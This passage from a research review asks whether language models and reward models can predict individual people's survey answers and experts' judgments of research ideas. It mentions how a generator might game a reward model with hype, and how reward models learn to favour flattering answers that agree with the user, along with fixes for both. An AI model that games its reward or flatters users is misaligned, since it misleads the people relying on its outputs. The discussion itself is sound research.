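A single answer doesn't reveal these parts, but the same people answered the same questions again in the fourth wave of Twin-2K-500. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable parts can make the two sets of deviations correlate, and the correlation equals the stable share of the variance. It was 0.612, which is the source of the 61.2 per cent in the last section. Of those 61.2 points, 6.4 come from people's usual deviations and 54.8 from their deviations on particular questions.

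People therefore differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, and much less in whether they give high or low answers in general. An editor's general severity would be a usual deviation, while unusual strictness about one essay would be a question-specific one. The language model recovered about a third of the usual deviations, but only about a tenth of the question-specific signal. People's own earlier answers recovered only 58 per cent of that signal because they also contain noise.

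Recovery of the question-specific signal depended heavily on the question. The table gives percentage points of the variance in deviations within each group.

| Questions | Stable question-specific signal | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support this policy? (10 policies) | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| What share of the public supports it? (the same 10) | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
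| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The record includes each person's party and political ideology, which are strong clues to whether someone supports a policy but weaker clues to how popular that person thinks it is. Most of the other 29 questions come from experiments on judgment, and people differed on them in stable ways almost as much as they did on policy support. The model recovered practically none of those differences.

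The election survey shows a similar pattern. Answers from an older model, GPT-3, accounted for 21 per cent of the variation between people in ideology and 19 per cent in party identification, but only 0.05 per cent in patriotism.

Peng and colleagues, however, found lower correlations on political outcomes than on other outcomes. Their questions were often less direct than asking whether someone supports a policy. One study, for example, asked about people who donate to both parties. The two findings can both be true if success depends less on the topic than on whether the record contains something closely related to the question.

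The swap test suggests that the models' predictions captured something about each participant, though some of it may be demographic. The best set-up explained 4.44 per cent of the variance in deviations on Peng and colleagues' new studies, but almost none after Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants. Predictions based only on demographics would also fail after the swap, because a random stranger usually differs in age, party and income too. Demographics alone explained 2.19 per cent, about half as much as the best set-up. Newer models given the full record did no better than that set-up, with GPT-5 explaining 2.19 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81 per cent.

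### When fine-tuning helps and when it hurts

Park and colleagues got their highest score, 75.2 per cent, from a fine-tuned model, but Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning made two other models worse at telling people apart.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on the remaining participants. They rotated the groups so that every participant was in a test group. The model therefore predicted new people's answers to questions it had seen in training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 69.0 per cent. When they trained it with demographics in place of the interviews and surveys, it scored 62.2 per cent. Learning the typical answer to each question therefore cannot account for most of its success. The model seems to have learned which interview remarks and survey answers go with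 which answers to the target questions.

The two models that got worse had different training.

| Model | Training data | Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, from Park and colleagues | Other people's records and their answers to the target questions | The same questions, new people | Answers matched | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1, from Peng and colleagues | Participants' answers to the earlier survey | New studies | Question-specific signal, in points of variance | 4.31 | 1.71 |
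| GPT-4.1-mini, from Toubia and colleagues | 500 people's records with answers attached | Withheld questions | Question-specific signal, in points of variance | 5.67 | 0.52 |

The measures also differ, and a model that matches more answers may not be better at telling people apart. A model can also produce a more realistic range of answers but assign them to the wrong people. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question varied 63 per cent as much as people's did before fine-tuning and 93 per cent as much afterwards, but its predictions of individuals became worse. Its average answers also moved further from the human averages, from 8.6 points away to 20.3.

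But the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict, because Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned model also scored lower than the untuned one on ordinary accuracy (69.6 per cent against 71.7).

The difference in training probably matters more. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.57 per cent of the variance in deviations on those experiments, but only 0.73 per cent on 40 experiments left out of its training. GPT-4o-mini, a different model without this fine-tuning, explained 1.50 per cent on the first set and 1.77 per cent on the second. The fine-tuned model may have scored higher on the first set partly because it memorised answers it could have seen in training. Even so, the result suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model how people's traits relate to particular questions, and that this knowledge doesn't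 carry over to new ones.

Toubia and colleagues' model fits this explanation less well. Its 500 training records probably included answers to the target questions, as Park and colleagues' did, yet it still got worse. The light training and small model may be why, but Toubia and colleagues do not report which participants they used or what the training rewarded, so the reason is unclear. A good test would score Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model on deviations from the item mean, both for questions it was trained on and for questions left out of its training.

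The magazine's publisher could not easily copy Park and colleagues' method, because it would need many other editors, each with a long record, who had already judged the submission for which the model has to predict the editor's judgment.

### Is the information missing, or unused?

A model may recover so little of what distinguishes a person because the record doesn't contain the relevant information, or because the model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues compared the language model with ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of the recorded answers and penalises large weights. For each target question, they fitted the weights to some participants' answers and used them to predict other participants' answers.

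On Peng and colleagues' new studies, the regression explained 9.0 per cent of the variance in deviations, against 4.4 per cent for the language model. On Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.4 per cent, against 5.3. The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information as the language models used. But the comparison favours the regression, because it estimates from other people's answers how each recorded trait relates to the target question. The language model has to infer these relationships from general knowledge, so it may have the relevant fact about a person but fail to infer what that fact implies.

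Even the regression's 15.4 per cent is only a quarter of the 61.2 per cent that is stable. The information needed to predict the rest may be missing from the records, or present in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Someone's personality scores and reasoning ability may have little to do with whether they would buy a particular fruit juice.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tried to help language models use the records better when predicting the 40 purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500. Their system read the purchase questions, proposed traits that might matter, looked for evidence of them in each person's other answers, and kept the traits that improved predictions. It settled on reluctance to spend and a taste for unusual brands, which were covered by seven survey answers in total. The system also wrote general instructions for using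 the traits, for example that reluctance to spend matters more for things a person doesn't need.

Deng and colleagues developed this shorter input on 20 people and 20 products, then tested it on 30 other people and the other 20 products. Replacing the full record with the seven answers and the instructions raised a small model's accuracy from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent against people's first set of decisions, and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent against their second. People repeated their own decisions 85 per cent of the time. Most of each person's record was apparently useless or distracting for this task.

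However, the gain may not come from capturing individual differences, because the new instructions were the same for everyone and could have improved predictions for any shopper. An additional analysis by Deng and colleagues gives reason to suspect this. They trained simple decision trees, which make predictions through a few yes-or-no splits, on the first 20 people's purchases. One tree used product features and the seven survey answers, and correctly predicted 65.8 per cent of the second set of decisions. Replacing a person's seven answers with someone else's didn't change any of its predictions. The tree had learned which products people tend to buy, and it still predicted better than the language model.

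A second tree used scores for the two traits in place of the seven answers. It was correct 68.5 per cent of the time with the person's own scores and 65.2 per cent with someone else's. The selected evidence therefore did contain some personal information, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In the experiments about judgment, none of the nine traits that Deng and colleagues tried detectably improved on a prompt with no personal information. Each comparison had at most 20 people, so they could have missed a small effect.

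The same team tried reorganising the record without selecting evidence for a particular task. In Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, a language model rewrites each record as three profiles: the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. In tests on 100 people with two small models, the profiles raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points compared with the full record.

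The profile of what people value accounted for most of the improvement, and it helped mainly with purchases. The profile of how they make decisions added no reliable overall gain. Ye and colleagues note that adding a profile also adds text, so they can't be sure that the type of content made the difference. Purchases make up a third of their overall score, and when every task counts equally, the improvement over the full record remains statistically significant for only one of the two models.

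Summarising a person's record does not in itself help. On Twin-2K-500, a model given a summary scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent when given the full text. Kinzinger and Hartmann also got better accuracy from people's complete past answers than from a written summary. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a decades-old household survey that was not designed for building simulated respondents. With 500 people and 183 held-out questions, the best of their 60 set-ups reached an accuracy of 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation across people was 0.59.

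That correlation is three times the average in Peng and colleagues' studies. The panel covers subjects such as work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, where one answer often constrains another. For example, someone who reports a full-time job has probably given predictable answers about working hours and income. The high correlation may therefore reflect how closely the questions are related more than how well the models understood the respondents.

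The General Social Survey may be easy to predict for a similar reason. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on demographics and other survey answers, with no language model involved, and matched 72.6 per cent of people's answers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the interviews and surveys but no one else's answers to the target questions, matched 72.8 per cent. So a strong language model can sometimes infer what the trees had to learn from other people's answers. This seems to work best when the record and the question are closely related.

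### From attitudes to judgments of quality

The best results in this section, on social attitudes and support for policies, probably overstate how well a general description of an editor would predict the editor's verdicts on essays. Someone's answer about immigration is closely related to their party, religion and other opinions, all of which a survey can record. An editor's verdict depends on the essay's content, and it is hard to predict from the editor's age or party how much contrary evidence they expect an essay to include.

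The models did worse on the questions in these studies that are closer to judgments of quality. In one of the classic experiments in Twin-2K-500, people rated a doctor's decision to operate. They rated it higher when the operation had succeeded, but the simulated respondents approved of it either way. In Peng and colleagues' studies, correlations were lower for questions that required people to evaluate something as good or bad. Deciding whether a product is worth its price is also a judgment about a particular object, and the right person's traits improved the better tree's accuracy on that task by only 3 points.

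In one respect, though, these studies set a harder task than the publisher's. The simulated respondents usually had to answer a new kind of question from general information about a person. Deng and colleagues' model, for instance, saw none of the test participants' decisions about other products. The publisher has a hundred of the editor's decisions on other submissions, which are much closer to the decision it wants to predict. An earlier answer to the same question would be more informative still, but the editor has never judged the new submission.

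How much those decisions help depends on whether the editor's disagreements with other people follow a pattern. Survey questions cover such different subjects that one unusual answer may reveal nothing about the next. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. Submissions to one magazine have more in common. If the editor rejects an essay for ignoring contrary evidence when colleagues would accept it, the same disagreement should recur with other essays with that flaw, and a hundred verdicts may be enough to show it. If each disagreement has a different cause, the hundred verdicts may help no more than the 500 survey answers did.

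## Can a model learn one expert's sense of quality?

Scientists who compare research proposals judge many texts of the same kind, as the magazine's editor does. Two research teams have tried to model individual scientists' choices, one using thousands of ratings per person and the other using only 15 comparisons.

### Two researchers, 2,000 ideas each

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started from 400 real requests for research ideas. Five language models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote one idea per request. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them, without knowing which model had written which idea. Three language models also rated the ideas, but their ratings bear on a different question and appear later.

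The team trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings for 320 of the requests. The training formula extends Bradley–Terry from two texts to five. It converts the researcher's five ratings for a request into probabilities, does the same with the model's five scores, and adjusts the model to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together. A second, smaller term pulls each score towards the rating itself. The team then tested each model on the other 80 requests by counting how often its scores put two ideas in the same order as the researcher's ratings, leaving out pairs that the researcher had rated equally. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of the pairs right.

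Gu and colleagues then ran a swap test.

| Whose ratings the model had to predict | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Each researcher's own model predicted their judgments best, but the other researcher's model came close. For PhD 1, the other researcher's model achieved 93 per cent of the own model's improvement over guessing (24.7 points out of 26.6). For PhD 2, it achieved 82 per cent. Most of what these models learned from 1,600 personal ratings was therefore common to both researchers.

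The personal part is 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 for PhD 2. Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, but their intervals for the language-model judges, calculated by resampling the same 80 requests, extend about 3 points either side. If the human intervals were equally wide, the one for PhD 2 would exclude zero and the one for PhD 1 would include it. The human intervals may well be wider, because a five-point scale produces many ties and each tie removes a pair from the test.

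The team's method of choosing the final models also slightly favours the matched ones. Training produced several versions of each reward model, and the team kept the version that did best on the same 80 requests, judged by the ratings of the researcher it was meant to copy. This gave PhD 1's model an advantage on PhD 1's test that PhD 2's model did not have. The effect is probably small, but it might explain part of the difference, which is only 1.9 points.

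What these gaps mean depends on how often the two researchers disagree. If they order 10 per cent of the pairs differently, the swap-test formula implies that PhD 2's model matches PhD 2's ordering on about 76 per cent of those pairs, and PhD 1's model matches PhD 1's on about 60 per cent. If they disagree on 20 per cent, the figures fall to 63 and 55 per cent. Gu and colleagues don't report the disagreement rate, so nobody outside the team can tell which estimates are closer to the truth.

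The researchers share judgments that not every competent judge would make. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings predicted PhD 1's order only 54 to 67 per cent of the time, and PhD 2's only 46 to 62 per cent. But these models differed from the ones trained on human ratings in other ways too. They read a literature review along with each idea, and they learned from the sum of seven separate scores instead of one overall reaction.

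The shared part could even be a surface cue. Five language models of very different strength wrote the ideas, and each has habits of wording. A reward model could learn to recognise those habits and score ideas by which model wrote them, regardless of their content. If both researchers usually preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas to Qwen3-8B's, this would help predict either researcher's ratings. A simple check would be to measure how well the authoring model's name alone predicts the ratings, or to test the reward models only on pairs of ideas written by the same model.

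### Writing ideas for one researcher

The second half of the TIGER project used the reward models to train idea generators. Qwen3-8B wrote eight ideas for a request, and reinforcement learning made the ideas with above-average rewards more probable. This kind of training carries the risk that the generator learns to write ideas that the reward model scores highly but the person doesn't like. For instance, it might learn to call every idea groundbreaking.

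To prevent that, a second language model first rewrote each idea in plain, restrained wording. Its instructions were to remove hype and unsupported certainty and leave the scientific content alone. The reward model scored the rewritten version, so the generator could gain nothing from boasting. A third model, the quality judge, read the original and scored it from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward was

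reward = taste score of the rewrite − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Each quality penalty was (4 − score)/4, so it ranged from zero for a perfect score to one point for a score of zero. The penalty for broken formatting was two points. The length penalty was zero up to 2,000 characters, then rose to a maximum of two points at 4,000.

Rewriting removes one kind of surface cue and leaves others, such as topic, structure and the number of technical terms. It also doesn't show whether the reward model had learned to respond to hype. To find out, the team could score the held-out ideas before and after rewriting and ask the researchers to rate both versions.

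The two researchers then compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 chose their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about 10 per cent of the time, and 17 or more about 29 per cent. Even a clear preference would not have shown whether the ideas suited that researcher in particular or were just better. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from the other's, which would have helped test this.

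### When the judges are language models

Gu and colleagues ran that test on the three language models that had rated the ideas: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model compared neutral rewrites of ideas from its own generator with those from each of the other two generators, using 30 pairs for each comparison. The models chose their own generator's idea in 128 of the 180 pairs, or 71 per cent. This can't be because one generator was better overall, since a model whose own generator was worse would then have chosen the better one's ideas. Promotional wording can't explain the result either, because the rewriting had removed it.

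So a generator can learn something particular to one judge from that judge's ratings, at least when the judge is a language model. Such judges may be easier to copy than people. Terra, Gemini and Haiku followed a fixed scoring scheme, and a reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Haiku's order 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77 and 80 per cent for the two humans. A reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's order 90.7 per cent of the time, so here too nearly all of what the reward models learned was common to both judges.

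The ablation results also depend on a language model's judgments. The team removed one component at a time and retrained the generator, and Terra compared the full system with each reduced version on 76 requests.

| Component removed | Terra chose the full system | Terra chose the reduced system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Reward model trained on Terra's ratings | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

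The general quality checks mattered more than the model of Terra's taste. This may be partly because the generator exploits the reward model's mistakes when the checks are removed, and partly because the checks overlap with the reward model, since Terra had also scored ideas for novelty, significance and feasibility. Removing the reward model still made a clear difference. The evidence for neutral rewriting is weaker, because a split of 45 to 31 or better would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. These results don't show how PhD 1 or PhD 2 would have chosen.

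### Six shared criteria and fifteen comparisons

Few experts will rate 2,000 ideas to train a personal model. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their method treats a proposal's quality on each criterion as the same for everyone, but lets the importance of each criterion vary from person to person.

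A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity (whether the method promises savings in computing resources). To compare proposals A and B, the method subtracts B's six scores from A's to get a list of differences, x. It then calculates

U = w · x + Σᵣ αᵣ · (aᵣ(A) − aᵣ(B))

and predicts A if U is positive and B if it is negative. The first part is a weighted sum like those in earlier sections, except that here the features have names. The second part adds conditional rules. For each rule r, aᵣ(A) is 1 if proposal A meets the rule's condition and 0 if it doesn't, and αᵣ is the size of the bonus or penalty. The weights for person u are

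wᵤ = w_pop + Δwᵤ

where w_pop holds the weights of a general "population" model and Δwᵤ is that person's departure from them. A person can also have rules of their own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, while B scores 2 and 3, and they tie on everything else. Then x is (1, −2). With population weights of 1.0 for novelty and 0.6 for generality, U is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model predicts B. For a researcher who gives novelty an extra 0.5, U is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the model predicts A. Suppose this researcher also has a personal rule that takes 0.8 off any highly novel proposal that offers nothing on computing resources. If the rule applies to A but not B, U falls to −0.5 and the model predicts B again. The rule works like the magazine editor's habit of demanding contrary evidence in essays but not in profiles.

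The method adjusts the weights first. If the same kind of error recurs, a language model proposes rules that might explain it. A program then tests each rule by repeatedly leaving out one of the person's comparisons and predicting it from the rest. With 15 comparisons, the program keeps a rule only if its condition applies in at least five, and if the rule corrects at least one wrong prediction, makes no correct prediction wrong, and raises the overall probability of the person's actual choices.

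#### Where the population model comes from

The "privileged hindsight" in the title concerns the shared parts of the method. Fan and colleagues rebuilt proposals from published papers by removing the results, so later events could show how each idea had turned out. During training, a teacher model had access to the finished papers, follow-up work and citations. It used them to diagnose mistakes by a student model that had only the proposals and earlier literature. The teacher could revise the student's scoring instructions, conditional rules and stored lessons, but could not pass on the answers. Automatic checks rejected revisions that leaked later information or failed to improve results on other proposals. One accepted revision reserved the top novelty score for a new building block, because the student had been giving that score to new arrangements of known ones.

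The population model learned from the majority votes of three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash), not from a population of physicists. The three models had seen the later evidence when they voted on which idea was better.

#### What the personal data added

Each of the seven researchers judged 10 more pairs of proposals for the test. A prediction counted only if it was right whichever proposal came first, and choices the researcher felt surer about carried more weight. Every method in the table used GPT-5.5 except the fine-tuned small model, which was the best of the alternatives that Fan and colleagues tried.

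| Method | Score on the seven researchers |
|---|---|
| The person's 15 comparisons in the prompt | 0.479 |
| A written profile based on them | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuned small model with examples | 0.642 |
| Population model, with nothing about the person | 0.680 |
| Population model and personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population model, personal weights and personal rules | 0.693 |

Personalisation explains little of the gap between 0.479 and 0.693. A model given no information about the researcher scored 0.680, so personal weights and rules together added 0.013. With 70 test verdicts, one verdict of average weight is worth 0.014, so the gain from personalisation is about the size of one more correct answer.

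The scoring rule may also understate how well prompting works, because it counts a pair as wrong if the language model's choice changes when the order is reversed. The formula can't make that error, since swapping A and B only reverses the sign of U. Prompting results depended heavily on the language model. With Claude Opus 5, a written profile scored 0.634 and the full method 0.664.

A weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained more from the personal data. Its score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 with all 15, a gain of about five verdicts. But it was 0.648 after 13 comparisons and 0.599 after 14, which shows how unstable scores are on a test this small. The gain also may not be specific to this expert. If the weaker population model had a fault that affected everyone, 15 comparisons from any quantum researcher might have corrected it.

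The starting point mattered more than the personal adjustments. When Fan and colleagues replaced their population model with three other automatic judges, one of them trained on citations, and adapted each to the same researchers, the scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667. *Undertone* (2026), a study of taste in images with more data, found a similar pattern. The correlation between its predictions and a person's real rankings of pictures rose from 0.648 with 10 of their ratings to 0.676 with 100. Versions fitted to that person alone did worse, and the improvement came from what the system had learned from other raters. Shared opinion also dominated the survey results.

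#### Two researchers who chose oppositely

The best evidence for personal learning in the Tsinghua study comes from two of the seven participants, U04 and U05, who judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The method used the same criterion scores for both, so only their personal weights and rules could make its predictions differ.

| Proposal A / proposal B | U04 chose | U05 chose | Population model | Fitted to U04 | Fitted to U05 |
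|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue processing / non-unitary dynamics | B | A | A | B | B |
| Optimal quantum simulation / Fourier-based method | A | B | A | A | B |
| Optimal quantum simulation / circuit-efficient randomised methods | A | B | B | A | B |
| Linear matrix differential equations / Gibbs expectation | B | A | A | B | A |
| Quantum Hamiltonian descent / provably efficient algorithm | B | A | A | A | A |

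The population model makes one prediction for both people, so it got five of these ten verdicts right. The fitted models got eight right. They predicted both people correctly on three pairs, but on only one pair when they had personal weights and no conditional rules, so the rules apparently captured something that the weights could not.

On the five pairs where the researchers agreed, fitting didn't improve total accuracy. The population model predicted six of the ten verdicts correctly, and so did the fitted models combined, which gained one for U04 and lost one for U05. Over all ten pairs, correct predictions rose from four to eight for U04 but fell from seven to six for U05, whom the population model already suited fairly well.

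The published predictions also allow a swap test, in which each model is scored on the other person's choices. U04's model is right about eight of U04's choices and five of U05's. U05's model is right about six of U05's choices and three of U04's. Each model gets three more verdicts right for its own person than for the other, a much larger gap than those in TIGER. But Fan and colleagues picked this pair of researchers to illustrate disagreement, ten verdicts per person is very few, and some proposals appear in more than one pair. The other five researchers could show a smaller gap or none. The example also doesn't identify the rules behind the predictions, so U04 and U05 haven't been able to say whether they recognise them.

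With only seven people and 70 test verdicts, chance could have greatly affected the score. If we ignore the weighting, a score of 0.69 on 70 verdicts has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.80. The test pairs were new, but the proposals in them could have appeared in a researcher's 15 training comparisons, which would make the test easier than judging unfamiliar work. The results for 100 simulated researchers enlarge the sample but are not evidence from people. In the half based on real scientists' publication records, personal weights and rules raised the score from 0.537 to 0.588.

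Fan and colleagues also put the method into a website where 20 researchers from several fields browsed proposals. When the personalised ranking and a language model prompted with the person's history picked different proposals, the site displayed them side by side without showing which method had picked each one. Users engaged more with the personalised ranking's choice in 68 per cent of the cases that had a winner. This result doesn't isolate the effect of personal taste, because the live test didn't include the population model alone.

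### How far do experts agree?

Both projects treat an expert's verdict as the right answer. Anthropic's benchmark of AI safety research proposals shows how unreliable a single verdict can be. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers independently scored each set of three, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

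The team measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so a persuasive partner could not inflate it. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After discussion, agreement across all verdicts was 49 per cent. It rose only among verdicts reported with strong confidence, from 59 per cent before discussion to 68 per cent after, and the latter figure is based on about 60 comparisons. When the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement reached 83 per cent, but only 18 comparisons met that condition.

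Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
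| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about criteria in the sense used here. In one, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while a colleague marked it down as unoriginal. They understood each other but didn't change their rankings. A personal model ought to learn this kind of difference.

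If a researcher misreads a proposal, for example by skipping a paragraph, the original verdict doesn't record the mistake, so training will fit the low score to some property of the proposal. These errors mostly average out over 2,000 ratings, but with only 15 comparisons, two or three could teach the model a false rule.

Two researchers may care equally about whether a project will succeed and disagree only about whether its technique works. Fan and colleagues' formula gives both researchers the same criterion scores, so it can represent their different expectations only as different weights or rules. Its predictions may then be right for another proposal that uses the technique but wrong for one that uses a different technique. They will also go out of date as soon as a new result changes a researcher's mind about the technique.

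#### Models against researchers

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these verdicts 77 per cent of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

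The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the verdicts 60 per cent of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this model was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the others were not distinguishable at all. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the researchers had a discussion and the models worked alone. When two proposals answered the same question, the models tended to choose the more direct answer, although the instructions told them to avoid this bias. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

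TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers, and a model could do well on it without copying any one of them. The verdicts come from six people, one of whom supplied about 40 per cent, and the main test gives the models no examples of anyone's earlier choices. The 77 per cent figure measures how well other people's opinions match a verdict, not how often a researcher would repeat their own, so a good personal model of one researcher could in principle exceed it.

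In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' scores and comments to the prompt. The effect was inconsistent. Kimi K3 went from 59 to 66 per cent, Fable 5 from 60 to 59, and Claude Opus 5 from 51 to 41. The models' written explanations suggest one reason. Typically, a model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who usually gives a 3 and marks down ideas that rely heavily on synthetic data, then looked for those features in the new proposals. Baig and colleagues regard this as a crude shortcut, and it could be. But a researcher may also have good grounds for distrusting synthetic data, in which case the model has found one of the researcher's criteria. Changing only the source of the data in a few proposals and asking the researcher to score them again would show which explanation is right.

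The near-total lack of agreement before discussion seems to conflict with TIGER, where a model of one researcher predicted the other's ratings about 75 per cent of the time. The choice of ideas probably explains much of the difference. TIGER mixed ideas from weak and strong language models, so it included many poor ones that both researchers could dislike. Baig and colleagues began with 80 proposals per question from a single strong model, kept three and polished them. This removed the obviously weak proposals, which left people with less to agree about.

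On the magazine's full pile of submissions, a model could predict many of the editor's verdicts from opinions the editor shares with other readers. Verdicts on a shortlist of good essays would depend much more on the editor's own criteria and on chance, and the shortlist is where the publisher most needs to know what this particular editor would say. Asking the editor to judge the shortlist again a month later would show how much is chance. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report doing this with their researchers, so some of their personal models' errors may be ones that no model could avoid.

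## Does the copied judgment hold when wording, topic or date changes?

The models of individual scientists were tested on proposals very similar to the ones they had learned from. A magazine's submissions change more than that, because contributors pick up new habits of wording and subjects follow the news. The editor may also want different things in two years. A model that has learned the editor's criteria should cope with new wording and subjects, but even a perfect copy of the editor's judgment would become wrong if those criteria changed.

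Most of the evidence on changes in wording, topic or date comes from models trained on many people's pooled judgments. It shows how training goes wrong, and the mechanism is the same for one person's data, but it can't show how often a model trained on one person's judgments fails.

### How a score comes to depend on wording

Training with the Bradley–Terry formula widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected text, and any feature that chosen texts tend to have will help. Suppose the score is a · sourcing + b · length. After each pair, training changes b in proportion to

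(1 − p) · (length of the chosen text − length of the rejected text)

where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the chosen text is usually the longer one, b rises until the model is confident of its answers or until pairs with a shorter winner pull it back. In a record like the one where length and sourcing agreed in 95 cases out of 100, few pairs pull it back.

The same thing happens with tone. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes training data in which the chosen answers mostly agree with the user. The reward model learns to favour agreement, then ranks a flattering answer above a better one that contradicts the user. Ye and colleagues' remedy, PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of that name), adds two terms to the training formula. One gives more weight to pairs whose texts are similar in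 length, tone and other listed shortcuts. The other penalises correlation between the scores and those shortcuts. They report better accuracy on new data where the shortcuts no longer work.

The second term's penalty could push training on one person's record away from the right answer. Sourcing and length correlated at 0.90 in the example, so a score based only on sourcing would also correlate with length at 0.90 and be penalized for it. If the editor does care about sentence length, listing it as a shortcut would remove a real criterion.

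Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, check each training pair separately. Simple rules rewrite the chosen text to neutralise its formatting, padding or tone, and the researchers measure how far the gap between chosen and rejected moves. The pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty for rewrites that reverse the model's preference. If neutralising the tone shrinks a gap from 1.2 to 0.8, s is 0.4 and the pair counts for 60 per cent of its normal weight. The program recalculates the weights throughout training.

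DynaCF was tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs are those in which the better answer has the plainer style. After ordinary training, a 4-billion-parameter model got 41.3 per cent of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing. With DynaCF it got 50.0 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. Both models stayed at 90 or 91 per cent on the easy pairs, where style favours the better answer. DynaCF therefore stopped style from misleading the smaller model, but left it no better than chance on the hard pairs. Calculating the weights only once, before training, when the model had not yet picked up the cues it would later rely on, lowered the hard score to 38.5 per cent.

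Both methods assume that someone knows which features are superficial. That is a fair assumption about formatting when the data is pooled from many people. With one editor, someone has to check which features are superficial by showing both versions of a text to the editor as well as to the model. Nobody appears to have published that test for a reward model of one real person. Gu and colleagues came closest by having a second model rewrite ideas in neutral wording before the personal model scored them.

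### Taking away the easy signals

A reward model can also look better than it is because many test pairs contain a plainly worse text. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese chosen to avoid this. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. An automatic screen removed about 15 per cent of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

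Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7 per cent on these pairs, and fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 per cent. Reward models of this kind reach about 95 per cent on the objective tasks of an older benchmark, RewardBench.

The fall is large, but the claim that these models do no better than chance is too strong. One of the four reward models got 62.6 per cent of the 1,200 English pairs right, and the best judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro, got 68.7 per cent. Another of the four, built to assess mathematics, has the same English results as an unrelated reward model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

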